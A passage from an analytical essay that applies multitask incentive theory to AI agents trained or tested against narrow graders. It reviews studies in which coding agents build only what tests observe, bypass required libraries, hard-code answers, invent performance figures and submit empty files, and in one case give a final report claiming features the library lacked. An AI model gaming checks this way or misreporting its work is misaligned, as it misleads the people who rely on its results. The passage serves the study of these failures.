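Morales and colleagues concluded that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on the care patients received. In the theory's terms, most doctors seem to have had enough baseline willingness to keep prescribing the right drugs without a bonus, but not to keep ticking the boxes. The tick-box figures are harder to interpret, because foot screening takes time and some practices may have stopped doing it, not just stopped recording it.

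Payments affect behaviour both when they are withdrawn and when they are restored. Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, studied checks on weight, cholesterol and alcohol use for people with serious mental illness. Uptake fell immediately when the payments ended and rose again when they returned, a reversal that is hard to attribute to a passing trend.

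Ho and colleagues also raise the possibility that rewards weaken existing motivation. Across 14 groups of similar indicators with data on both changes, the median gain three years after payments began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after they ended was 3.9 points. The Holmström-Milgrom model treats baseline willingness as fixed, so removing a reward should return effort to its original level. If payment erodes willingness, effort should end up lower than that. But the two figures come from different periods, and ceiling effects may have limited the gains, so they are only weak evidence of erosion.

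None of these withdrawal studies measured whether unpaid care improved. The argument for fixed pay depends on effort returning to the neglected duties. Morales and colleagues had no data on care that was unpaid or hard to measure, so they could establish the harm from a weaker reward but not any benefit.

An experiment in Tower Hamlets, east London, has the same gap. Practices there could leave the national scheme without losing money and join one that paid for fewer clinical indicators and more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of the 36 practices did so. Their average score on the old indicators then fell to 88.5%, compared with 94.2% for the seven that stayed. It fell even on indicators that the new scheme still rewarded, which suggests that the disruption of changing schemes played a part.

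Excluding patients made some of the differences look larger than they were. Among new cancer patients whom practices did not exclude, 80% had a review on time at the practices that left and 97% at those that stayed. With the excluded patients counted, the figures were 63% and 62%. The practices chose their own scheme and the study covers only one year after the change, so it is weak evidence about cause. It also has no measure of the holistic care that the new scheme was supposed to encourage.

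### Ending league tables in Wales

Schools can be rewarded with reputation instead of money. England and Wales both published tables of each secondary school's results in the GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16. The Welsh government stopped at the start of the 2000s, while England continued. Welsh schools still prepared pupils for the same exams but faced less public pressure over the results.

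Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared pupils' progress in Wales and England before and after the change. According to a University of Bristol summary, they matched each Welsh school with a similar English one, using factors such as pupils' earlier attainment, local poverty and school funding. Results in the two countries were very similar up to 2001 and then diverged. Welsh pupils lost the equivalent of about two GCSE grades on average, according to Teaching Times' *Impact Of School Performance Information On Pupil Progress*. That could mean one grade lower in each of two subjects.

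The loss varied between schools. Burgess and colleagues reported in the published version that schools in the top quarter of the old tables showed no effect. Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results* reports that pupils in the bottom quarter lost about three grades. Schools with many poor pupils also did worse. A good school may have had enough baseline willingness, or enough pressure from ambitious parents, to perform well without the tables. The findings helped persuade the Welsh government to reverse the policy in 2011, according to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*.

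The comparison with England makes this better evidence than a before-and-after study, but other changes that occurred in only one of the two countries at about the same time could also explain the result. The study also measures outcomes by GCSE grades, the same results that the tables reported. Welsh schools may have used some of the freed effort for music, discussion or pupils' welfare, or they may have done less, and GCSE grades cannot show which.

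Hospital records from the same period show effects that a study of the target alone can miss. English hospitals faced public targets for their longest waiting times. The University of Bristol's *The success of 'naming and shaming'* reports that hospitals met these targets partly by concentrating each year on patients whose waits threatened the current or next target, at the expense of patients who had waited much less time.

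## Formal models that apply the theory to AI agents

Teachers, factory workers and doctors get tired, worry about their income and can leave for another job. The 1991 model uses all three facts, but none of them obviously holds for a language model. The prediction that agents neglect unmeasured duties can still hold for AI agents if people and language models share the cause of that neglect.

### The contract, term by term

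| Term in the 1991 model | Nearest counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Pay that rises with the score | Training updates that favour high-scoring behaviour, or a verdict the agent sees while it works |
| Personal cost of effort | A limit on text, tool calls or time |
| Dislike of risk | None in standard training |
| Option to quit | None |
| Baseline willingness | The effort the model gives to its mandate before training against the grader, or when no grader is present |
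| Knowledge of the grader | Unnecessary in training, but important when the agent can consult the grader |

Several of these rows reflect a difference between employees and AI agents that *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* points out. Employees have aims of their own, so an employer must give them a reason to pursue the employer's. An AI agent's aims come from its designer, and they conflict with the designer's own aims only because the reward the designer writes down differs from what the designer values. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* similarly suggested treating the "contract" with an AI as its motivations, which developers set directly.

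The theory's cost of effort applies to AI agents in a reduced form. Economists usually assume that extra work is unpleasant, but effort substitution requires only a limit on effort, such as a cap on the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model effort as a token budget, with quality rising more slowly as the budget grows. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) goes further and gives the agents a private cost of effort, but the experimenters build that cost into the game.

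In the 1991 model, the agent's dislike of risk is a reason to keep rewards weak, because the principal must compensate the agent for the risk of unlucky scores. A developer does not have to compensate an AI model for this risk, so only effort substitution remains as a reason for weak rewards. An unreliable grader still makes training less efficient. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes another way risk can matter, in which agents stop operating when their resources run out and so ignore losses that fall on the principal afterwards.

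Because a worker can quit, an employer must offer at least a minimum total pay. The developer of an AI agent faces no such minimum, so the salary in the 1991 contract has no role.

Baseline willingness is harder to apply to AI agents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compares a person and a robot who are both rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the person walks around it because law, custom and conscience add unwritten terms to the contract. A language model trained on human writing may have absorbed some of these terms, but nobody can assume it has absorbed enough. Unlike the rule about the vase, the duties in a mandate are explicit, so the question is how far the model follows instructions that nobody checks.

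*Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that incentive design addresses the wrong problem, because human agents often lack motivation while AI agents often lack competence. This objection is strong for an agent already at work but weaker for one in training, because training can teach a skill as well as change how often the model uses it.

### Neglect without shirking

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) contrasts the "rational laziness" of people, who cut corners to avoid effort, with AI misalignment, which it attributes partly to the difficulty of communicating goals. Training can also produce neglect when the instructions are clear and the agent has no wish to save effort.

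Suppose a coding agent can fit either thorough documentation or extra debugging into each attempt, but not both. Attempts with documentation pass the hidden tests 40% of the time, and those with extra debugging pass 50% of the time. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by a factor proportional to its pass rate. The ratio of undocumented to documented attempts then grows by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 per round. If the two kinds start out equally common, the ratio reaches 9.3 to 1 after ten rounds, and only about 10% of attempts include documentation.

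The agent can neglect documentation even if it does not dislike it, know that the tests do not check for it or intend to deceive anyone. Weaker optimisation preserves more of the documentation but lowers the pass rate. Stopping after three rounds would leave documentation in 34% of attempts, with an overall pass rate of 46.6% instead of 49.0%.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) analyses a duty that people cannot check from an agent's text alone. An agent told to read each file individually can promise to do so and then fetch all the files in one batch. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the text which method the agent had used. Training on their ratings would therefore do nothing to preserve the slower method if the faster one helped elsewhere.

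### Two earlier steps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* was an early attempt to apply the 1991 result to AI. In its example, designers can easily reward a self-driving car for a fast journey without speeding or crashing, but find it hard to reward making room for other drivers. The paper suggests that designers may have to reward speed less strongly than they could, and should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

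The paper also suggests rewarding an agent for the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs on a social network could be rewarded partly for the size of the network and penalised for bad publicity. The economic parallel is selling a firm to its manager, who then bears the consequences of every decision. These proposals are analogies, and the paper does not model how a trained system would respond to them.

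*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources. The agent keeps changing the world in ways that improve its objective. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

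Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 2 and the other two at about 6.8, total value is 17.6. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, total value rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

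The total therefore depends on when the process stops, just as the best reward in the 1991 model can be weak without being zero. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly prove that, under certain conditions, very capable systems with a fixed, imperfect objective cause catastrophes, while limiting their capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

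Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if an omitted attribute can fall very low. Neglecting documentation does limited harm, because the worst result is having none, but the harm from neglecting the security of customers' data may have no such limit.

### Wang and Huang's model

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the 1991 theory to AI most directly. It takes as axioms that work has several dimensions of quality, that evaluation captures only some of them, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that the agent has finite resources. A fifth axiom, about combinations of tools, matters only for a later result.

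Each duty i has a value wᵢ to the principal, and effort on it has diminishing returns. If the duty is measured, the grader gives it a reward weight rᵢ. The agent divides a fixed budget as if the duties had these effective weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured duty
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured duty

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the grader has in the agent's behaviour, and the principal's own values have the remaining weight, 1 − λ. Investigators would estimate λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The agent need not calculate anything, as long as it behaves as if it used these weights.

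Proposition 1 follows from comparing effective weights with true values. An unmeasured duty's effective weight is only 1 − λ times its true value, while a measured duty's weight is the same fraction of its value plus a reward. Because the budget is fixed, effort on the unmeasured duties falls below the principal's ideal, and the work as a whole is worth less.

Suppose an agent has two duties, each with a value of 1, and only one is measured, with r = 1. Effort e on a duty produces 2√e units of quality, and the agent has a total effort budget of 1. The marginal quality from effort is therefore 1/√e, so the agent divides its effort between the duties in proportion to the square of their effective weights.

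| λ | Effective weights (measured, unmeasured) | Effort on measured duty | Effort on unmeasured duty | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.68 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.19 |

When λ is 0.9, the agent almost abandons the unmeasured duty, but the principal loses only 23% of the attainable value. The loss would be larger if the job were worthless without that duty, as in the home renovation example.

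The proposition follows from its assumptions, but it optimistically assumes that an agent with no grader divides its effort exactly as the principal would wish. A real model might neglect documentation even without a grader.

### The missing cost of a weak reward

In this model, lowering λ always helps, and the ideal agent ignores the grader. That isn't guaranteed in the 1991 model, because a worker without a reward may do very little. Here that can't happen, because the agent must use its entire fixed budget.

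The parameter λ also combines the strength of the reward with the agent's conscientiousness, which the 1991 model separates. Under a fixed budget, only the ratio between the weights affects the division of effort, so the same λ can describe a strong reward for a conscientious agent or a weak reward for a less conscientious one. Reducing λ could mean weakening the reward or making the agent more conscientious, which are very different tasks for a developer.

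To separate them, suppose the agent has a baseline willingness of 0.1 for each duty and a reward of 0.9 for the measured one. The weights are then 1.0 and 0.1, as in the last row of the table, so a fixed budget gives a value of 2.19. Removing the reward leaves both weights at 0.1, so the agent divides its whole budget evenly and the value rises to 2.83.

Now suppose the agent chooses its total effort, and the marginal cost of effort equals the total it already supplies. With the reward, total effort is about 1.00 and the value to the principal is again 2.19. Removing the reward corrects the imbalance, but total effort falls to 0.27 and the value falls by a third, to 1.47.

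AI agents can resemble either case. A developer can cap the tokens an agent may use, but the agent can often stop before reaching the cap. Training against tests may also teach the agent to write better code, so weaker optimisation can leave it less skilled even if every attempt has the same length. Wang and Huang's result therefore gives more support to the prediction that agents will neglect unmeasured duties than to weak rewards as a remedy.

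A larger budget would not necessarily help. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, also treat computing effort as a budget and find that a larger one increases output without changing which mixes of output a reward can produce. In the example above, doubling the budget likewise leaves the shares at 99% and 1%.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) keeps capacity fixed but adds a market. Each firm's AI agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less use for labour and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable at the margin, which discourages further diversion.

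Owners in this model cannot change the agent's reward rule, but in one extension they can pay for verification that makes diverting capacity less attractive to the agent. If all firms verify more, wages rise and offset part of the benefit, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off. Pinter's agents divert capacity to something worthless, so the model fits padding better than it fits neglecting one real duty for another.

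### One score can cover several duties

Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator that gives a single score, however sophisticated, covers only one dimension of quality because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This is their answer to the objection that one evaluator could judge the whole job.

This conflicts with the earlier result on congruity, in which a single score captured all the attainable value because it rewarded every duty in the right proportion. It also conflicts with the paper's own effective weights, which describe a grader that adds up rewards for several measured duties. If one score gives both duties in the example a weight of 1, the agent splits its effort evenly between them, whatever the value of λ.

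Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan show that an agent may neglect a duty that would raise its score if another duty raises it more. In their model, the reward depends on coarse features, which may add several kinds of content together. If the only feature combines code comments and documentation but gives comments more weight, the agent writes only comments. Combining the work of several copies of a model, each with a different reward, can sometimes produce a mix that no single reward could.

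With a single combined score, a developer also cannot tell which duty needs attention. A fall from 80 to 70 could mean worse code or worse documentation. Separate scores would help with diagnosis even where a combined score would lead the agent to divide its effort correctly.

Broadening the score helps more when the agent relies more on it. In the two-duty example, covering the second duty recovers 23% of the attainable value when λ is 0.9, but only 5% when λ is 0.5. Wang and Huang call broader evaluation and a lower λ complements, but in this example they are substitutes, because each helps less once the other is in place.

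### Duties that help each other

The model also assumes that effort on one duty does not improve performance on another. Suppose the unmeasured duty is writing the agent's own tests, which catch bugs and so make the code more likely to pass the hidden tests. Let the measured quality of the code be 2√e₁ + √e₂, where e₁ is effort on the code and e₂ is effort on the agent's tests. The principal values this quality and also gains 2√e₂ from having the tests. When λ is 0.9, the agent gives 26% of its effort to its own tests instead of 1%. This is still below the ideal, which rises to 69%.

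Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce neglect but argue that some will remain. Their argument holds if the agent would have divided its effort perfectly without the grader. But if it would have spent only 10% of its effort on tests, a grader that fully determined its behaviour would raise that share to 20%, and the reward would improve the agent's work on the unmeasured duty.

### Predicting which duties will suffer

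Wang and Huang's distortion index is the effective weight of a duty divided by its true value. When λ is 0.5, the index is 1 for the measured duty in the example and 0.5 for the unmeasured one. Developers can often inspect the reward models used in training, so they could calculate how much each quality affects the score before they train an agent. If human raters prefer pleasant answers to accurate ones, for instance, the index should indicate a risk that the agent will flatter users.

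Whether a duty receives too little effort depends on how its index compares with the other duty's. Wang and Huang instead state that a measured duty receives too little effort if its index is below 1. A counterexample is the case with λ = 0.5 when r is lowered from 1 to 0.8. The measured duty's index falls to 0.9, but the duty still receives 76% of the effort, well above the ideal 50%, because the other duty's index is even lower.

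The index also gives every unmeasured duty the same score, 1 − λ, so a developer could not use it to judge whether documentation or security was at greater risk of neglect.

Nadaf (2026) turned the index into software for examining reward models in *reward-lens*. Nadaf also proposed an experiment that would deliberately leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, calculate the index, and then train an agent to see whether that quality declined. The experiment had not been run when the paper appeared in April 2026.

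### Larger sets of tools

Wang and Huang's most distinctive claim is that neglect grows as agents gain tools. Their fifth axiom assigns at least one dimension of quality to each tool and another to each pair of tools that interact, such as whether the agent passes the right search results to a calculator. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

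Coverage falls under these assumptions, but neglect does not necessarily increase as coverage falls. We can extend the earlier example to many equally valuable duties, keeping λ at 0.9 and r at 1.

| Share of duties measured | Share of attainable value lost |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 23% |
| 1/10 | 42% |
| 1/100 | 23% |
| 1/1,000 | 4% |

As coverage falls, the loss eventually shrinks because the agent gets diminishing returns from putting more effort into the few duties still measured. It spreads the rest of its effort over the unmeasured duties in the proportions the principal wants. With no measured duties at all, the grader causes no distortion. Proposition 2 therefore fails at the step where Wang and Huang assume that distortion always rises as coverage falls. The loss could keep growing if the reward for each remaining measured duty also increased, but their proposition does not require that.

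Counting dimensions may also overstate how hard evaluation is. A hidden test of the finished library can detect when the agent combines any of its tools badly, without a separate check for every pair of tools.

Wang and Huang predict that the same model will do worse on unevaluated duties when it has more tools. A direct test would vary the tools while keeping the task and grader fixed, and check performance on duties that the grader doesn't score. No published experiment appears to have done this, although several come close.

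In some studies, extra tools impair the main task. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2% of 500 questions when they had no tool, but only 63.5% when they had a related tool they did not need. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it used the tool in only 7.8% of trials. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites other studies in which models chose tools less accurately as the number of tools grew.

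Other papers find little harm or even a benefit. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports that changing a coding agent's tools altered its methods and costs, but pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. In *InData* (2025), large models analysed data better with all 100 tools than with only the ones they needed, whereas small models did better with fewer. These results cover only measured performance, so they cannot show whether the agents neglected anything else.

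In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, chains of one to seven linked tasks while keeping the tools fixed. Thaman looked for shortcuts such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. The fifth task was the first whose result the agent could not check for itself, which may explain the increase better than chain length does.

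Many of these shortcuts were cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also distinguishes cheating from underinvestment in unmeasured quality. One agent had to train and evaluate a small statistical model, but the visible checker required only three performance figures and a model file. The agent invented the figures and submitted an empty file. Thaman's results suggest that longer jobs give agents more reason to take shortcuts, but Thaman did not test whether having more tools leads agents to neglect more of their duties.

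## Experiments in which a coding agent can run its grader

Ma and colleagues made the kind of comparison that Wang and Huang's model requires. They observed two commercial coding agents doing the same job in every run, and the agents could use the tests as a grader while they worked in some runs but not in others.

### A library, a demo and 222 tests

The agents had to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of parts for web pages. Users can select and sort rows, resize columns and move around the table with the keyboard. The original uses React, a framework for web applications, and the agents had to reproduce it as a reusable library for Angular, another framework. They could read the original's code, so the correct behaviour was unambiguous.

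The tests operate the table in a web browser, so they need a demo, which is a set of sample pages that display the table. A demo can get each behaviour from the library or from its own code, and the test results are the same either way. But the agent was asked to provide the behaviour as reusable building blocks, "not as monolithic demos", and warned that the automated checks covered only a subset of what was required. It therefore had an explicit duty to put the behaviour in the library, but the tests did not measure whether it had done so.

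Both agents were versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in all:

- **No tests.** The agents checked their work however they liked and stopped when they believed it was complete.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agents could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. Their instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
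- **Tests without the warning.** The instructions told the agents to verify their work with the tests, and to stop when the tests passed and they had covered what the task required.

Because the researchers could not tell from the score where a behaviour came from, they inspected the code for the table's selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They looked for two faults: the library lacked one of these parts, or the library had it but the demo used a separate copy.

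To check these verdicts, the researchers disabled parts of the library and ran the tests again. In one Claude run, disabling the library's resizing code reduced the tests passed from 29 of 29 to 17. In a GPT run with the same perfect score, disabling it changed nothing, because the demo had its own resizing code. They did this for all 12 parts that a demo had ignored and for three that a demo had used. The results matched the inspection in all 15 cases.

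### Better scores and unused libraries

| Condition | Agent | Scores out of 222 | Parts of the table that bypassed the library, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 (researchers' demos) |
| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 (researchers' demos) |
| Tests with a warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 (researchers' demo in the last run) |
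| Tests without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They wrote unit tests, which check pieces of code in isolation, and these did not cover what happens when a user clicks or drags. Only one of the six agents considered a fuller test in a browser, but it decided its unit tests were enough, and its library lacked 33 of the behaviours.

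With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven runs, two by Claude and five by GPT, the demo contained behaviour that the library should have supplied. In the most extreme case, GPT delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, while its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing as implemented. Four Claude runs combined a perfect score with a library that the demo really used, so passing the tests and building a working library do not always conflict.

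When Claude had the tests, it also left out files that help make a library easy to publish and maintain. All three runs without the tests included a package manifest, which prepares an Angular library for publication, and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of the six runs with the tests included a manifest or unit tests. The instructions asked for a "production-grade" library but did not specifically request these files. Claude usually chose different build tools when it had the tests, which partly explains the missing manifests. Leaving out unit tests may also have been sensible, since Claude already had a better suite to check its work.

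The warning that the tests were not the goal may have helped Claude, whose demos used the library in all three runs with the warning and in one of three without it. GPT still bypassed the library in both of the runs where it used the tests despite the warning. With so few runs, even Claude's result could be luck, since both of its faulty runs would lack the warning one time in five if the two prompts had the same effect. The prompt without the warning also left out some advice on how to structure the code, including where to keep the table's state, which is close to what the researchers inspected.

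In the remaining GPT run, the agent opened the test tool's help page but never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes with a library and no demo, and the library scored 161, within the range of the runs without tests. Ma and colleagues infer that using the tests, not just having them available, leads agents to bypass the library. This run is thin support for that, because it is a single case and the agent chose not to use the tests. The agent also wrote no unit tests, so an agent can skip writing them even when it never runs the test suite available to it.

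### How far the comparison with a contractor goes

These results resemble the case of the home contractor. The agents without tests showed some baseline willingness to build a proper library, but averaged only 170 out of 222. On this reading, a company that removed the tests would get a better library structure but lose about a quarter of the tested behaviour.

However, nobody paid the agents for passing, and their weights did not change during the run. The tests also showed the agents which behaviours were missing, so removing the tests removes useful feedback as well as a possible distraction. By contrast, a contractor who is offered no bonus for finishing on time can still see whether the job is on time. Earlier training may have taught the models to treat passing tests as success, but Ma and colleagues leave that question open.

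Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and for 65 to 221 minutes with them, running the suite 35 to 114 times. No run hit a limit on time or tokens. In 12 of the 20 cases where a demo bypassed the library, the agent did extra work by writing the same part twice, once in the library and once in the demo. It seems more likely that the agents treated the tests as the definition of the job. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness [the test system] can observe". Such remarks come from summaries of a model's reasoning, so they are at most suggestive evidence.

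The conditions differed in other ways too. Agents with the tests received a copy of the original's demo pages and had to build a demo before they could run anything. This gave them extra work and a convenient place to put the behaviour.

The baseline is a more serious problem because the agents without tests delivered no demo that the tests could use. The researchers therefore wrote one for each library and connected it to the library's code. Those demos could hardly bypass the library, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence of what the agents would have done. The scores also depend somewhat on the researchers' work. One demo supplied behaviour missing from the library, and correcting it lowered a GPT score from 170 to 148.

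A fairer comparison is whether each library contained the four parts at all. With access to the tests, 8 of 48 parts were missing, spread over three of the 12 runs. Without it, 1 of 24 was missing, because one Claude library had no code for arrow-key navigation, although the study's main results record no fault there. In the other 12 cases of bypassing, the library did contain the part, but nobody measured how well it worked. The researchers could also have written their own demos for those libraries and compared the scores with the 148 to 189 achieved without the tests. The study is strong evidence that a near-perfect score does not guarantee a working library, but much weaker evidence that access to the tests made the libraries worse.

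Ma and colleagues call the behaviour "building to the test". They distinguish it from teaching to the test, which leaves pupils less able than their scores suggest, because here the fault lies in the product rather than the agent's ability. They also distinguish it from reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents did not exploit any flaw in them. They attribute the behaviour to agents' failure to check a product as its users would unless prompted. This would explain both the unfinished libraries and the unused ones. It also suggests teaching agents to choose better checks rather than weakening their rewards.

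### What agents miss without an outside check

Other experiments support the finding that agents without a grader leave work unfinished. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asks agents to write whole software projects from a description. When its developers revealed all the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4%. They did not examine whether anything untested got worse.

The agents' own tests are a poor substitute for the hidden tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add to a program in stages, the hidden tests for the new feature passed in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing its own tests barely predicted whether an agent would pass the hidden ones.

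In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average. They completed 59% when, after each failed request, they received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair their code. The message did not reveal any tests, so even limited feedback helped.

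It also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had previously worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agent may have concentrated on the failed request and taken less care with older features, as effort substitution would predict. But each repair is also another chance to break something, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Other graders narrower than the instructions

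No published study appears to have repeated Ma and colleagues' experiment with the same inspection of unmeasured work. In the most similar studies, agents can run a limited set of tests, and researchers then apply a fuller set.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or a compiler. The agents could run the visible tests, which checked features one at a time, but not the hidden tests, which combined features in ways the instructions already required. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces could not work together.

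The study counts the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking. This is too broad, because combining features is harder than building them separately, and an agent may have failed at it without reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation. The study had no condition in which agents worked without visible tests, so it cannot establish that the tests caused the failures.

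Its case study of a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision comes closer to neglect of a separate duty. The developers had tested the compiler on a large suite of valid programs. In Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests, it handled valid programs well but often accepted invalid ones, such as a program that passes three values to a function designed for two. A compiler should reject these, but the original suite never checked whether it did. Again, nobody knows whether the compiler would have rejected more invalid programs if its developers had not used the suite.

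In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 received precise specifications for three small services and a few visible tests of ordinary use. Its programs passed the full hidden test suites in all 15 runs. For example, in every run of one service, it correctly tied the keys that prevent duplicate payments to the user rather than the login session, although neither the visible tests nor its own tests checked this. An agent can therefore fulfil an unmeasured requirement even when it has access to a narrow grader.

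Task size may explain part of the contrast. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks that took under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that took over 25,000. The two studies also used different agents, and Sion and April checked only whether the programs behaved correctly, not whether they were well documented or easy to reuse.

Fixing one fault can also break existing functions. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, showed two older models the real acceptance tests for repairs to published software. Of the repairs that passed those tests, 5.8% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.3% by GPT-4o broke something else. In a related experiment, the models revised their code to pass tests that a model had written. Claude's revised code failed the real tests in 14 of 22 cases when Claude could read the model-written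 tests, and in 13 of 18 when Claude saw only whether its code passed them. Hiding the tests' contents therefore did not clearly stop Claude from fitting its code too narrowly to them.

Agents also differ in how they respond to a visible score. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write a program that recognises Quran verses in imperfect speech transcripts. The agents could see the score and were to keep only changes that improved it. In each of its three runs, Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its program as answers to particular examples. Claude didn't write in any answers and ended with a worse score. The memorising stopped in a second study, in which the researchers added hidden examples, told the agents about them, stopped showing the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another.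 Any of these changes could be responsible.

Memorising answers is closer to cheating than to neglect, and the instructions emphasised the score more than those in the table experiment did. Still, Codex ran on GPT-5.5, which also bypassed the library more often than Claude did. Both studies had only three runs per agent in each condition, too few to establish this as a trait of either company's models.

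### Giving agents feedback on more duties

If a narrow grader leads an agent to neglect other duties, showing the agent more measures might reduce the neglect. Zhao and colleagues tried adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database, but it grew by 25 points for a C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The gap is an imperfect measure, because harder visible tests can shrink it by lowering the visible score without improving the program.

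*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment with four models. After each change to the code, agents received a report on how much of the new code their own tests ran, a report on overly complex functions, or both. A comparison group received the same general reminder just as often but no measurements. The researchers then measured how much of each program's complexity was in functions with more than ten possible paths, which are hard to understand and change.

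On a benchmark where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, giving agents only the report on testing made this figure worse for three of the four models, and by about 6 percentage points with all four pooled. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that feedback on one duty can harm performance of another. Adding the report on complexity more than reversed the harm. With both reports, the average share stayed at or below 2.2% at every stage, while three of the models finished between 43% and 70% with only the reminder.

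The broader feedback did not clearly reduce the number of hidden tests the programs passed. No individual model showed a statistically significant change, although one combined analysis found a small loss on the same benchmark. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminder alone lowered the complexity figure by 38 percentage points compared with no message, and adding the report on complexity lowered it by only another 4.5. Some neglect may therefore come from what an agent is paying attention to, which a developer can change without a grader.

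Agents can also satisfy a measure of complexity by splitting functions into smaller pieces, even if the program becomes no simpler. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions that a program used only once back into the surrounding code, 8–18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. But total branching in these models' programs had fallen by 14–21%, so the agents had also done some real simplification. Agents do not always pursue a perfect score, either. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent improving code against a visible health score stopped short of full marks when it judged that a remaining flaw was inherent in the algorithm.

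## Training runs against incomplete rubrics

The coding agents in the preceding experiments could consult a grader, but their weights did not change while they worked. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used a grader to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and 19,800 science questions in others. The grader, a second model, judged each answer against a rubric. The trained model saw only the questions, so any change in its answers came from the reward and not from reading the criteria.

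### From criteria to a reward

Each question had its own rubric, with about 26 criteria on average in the medical sample that the researchers analysed. Suppose criterion k has weight wₖ, and the judge's verdict gₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is then

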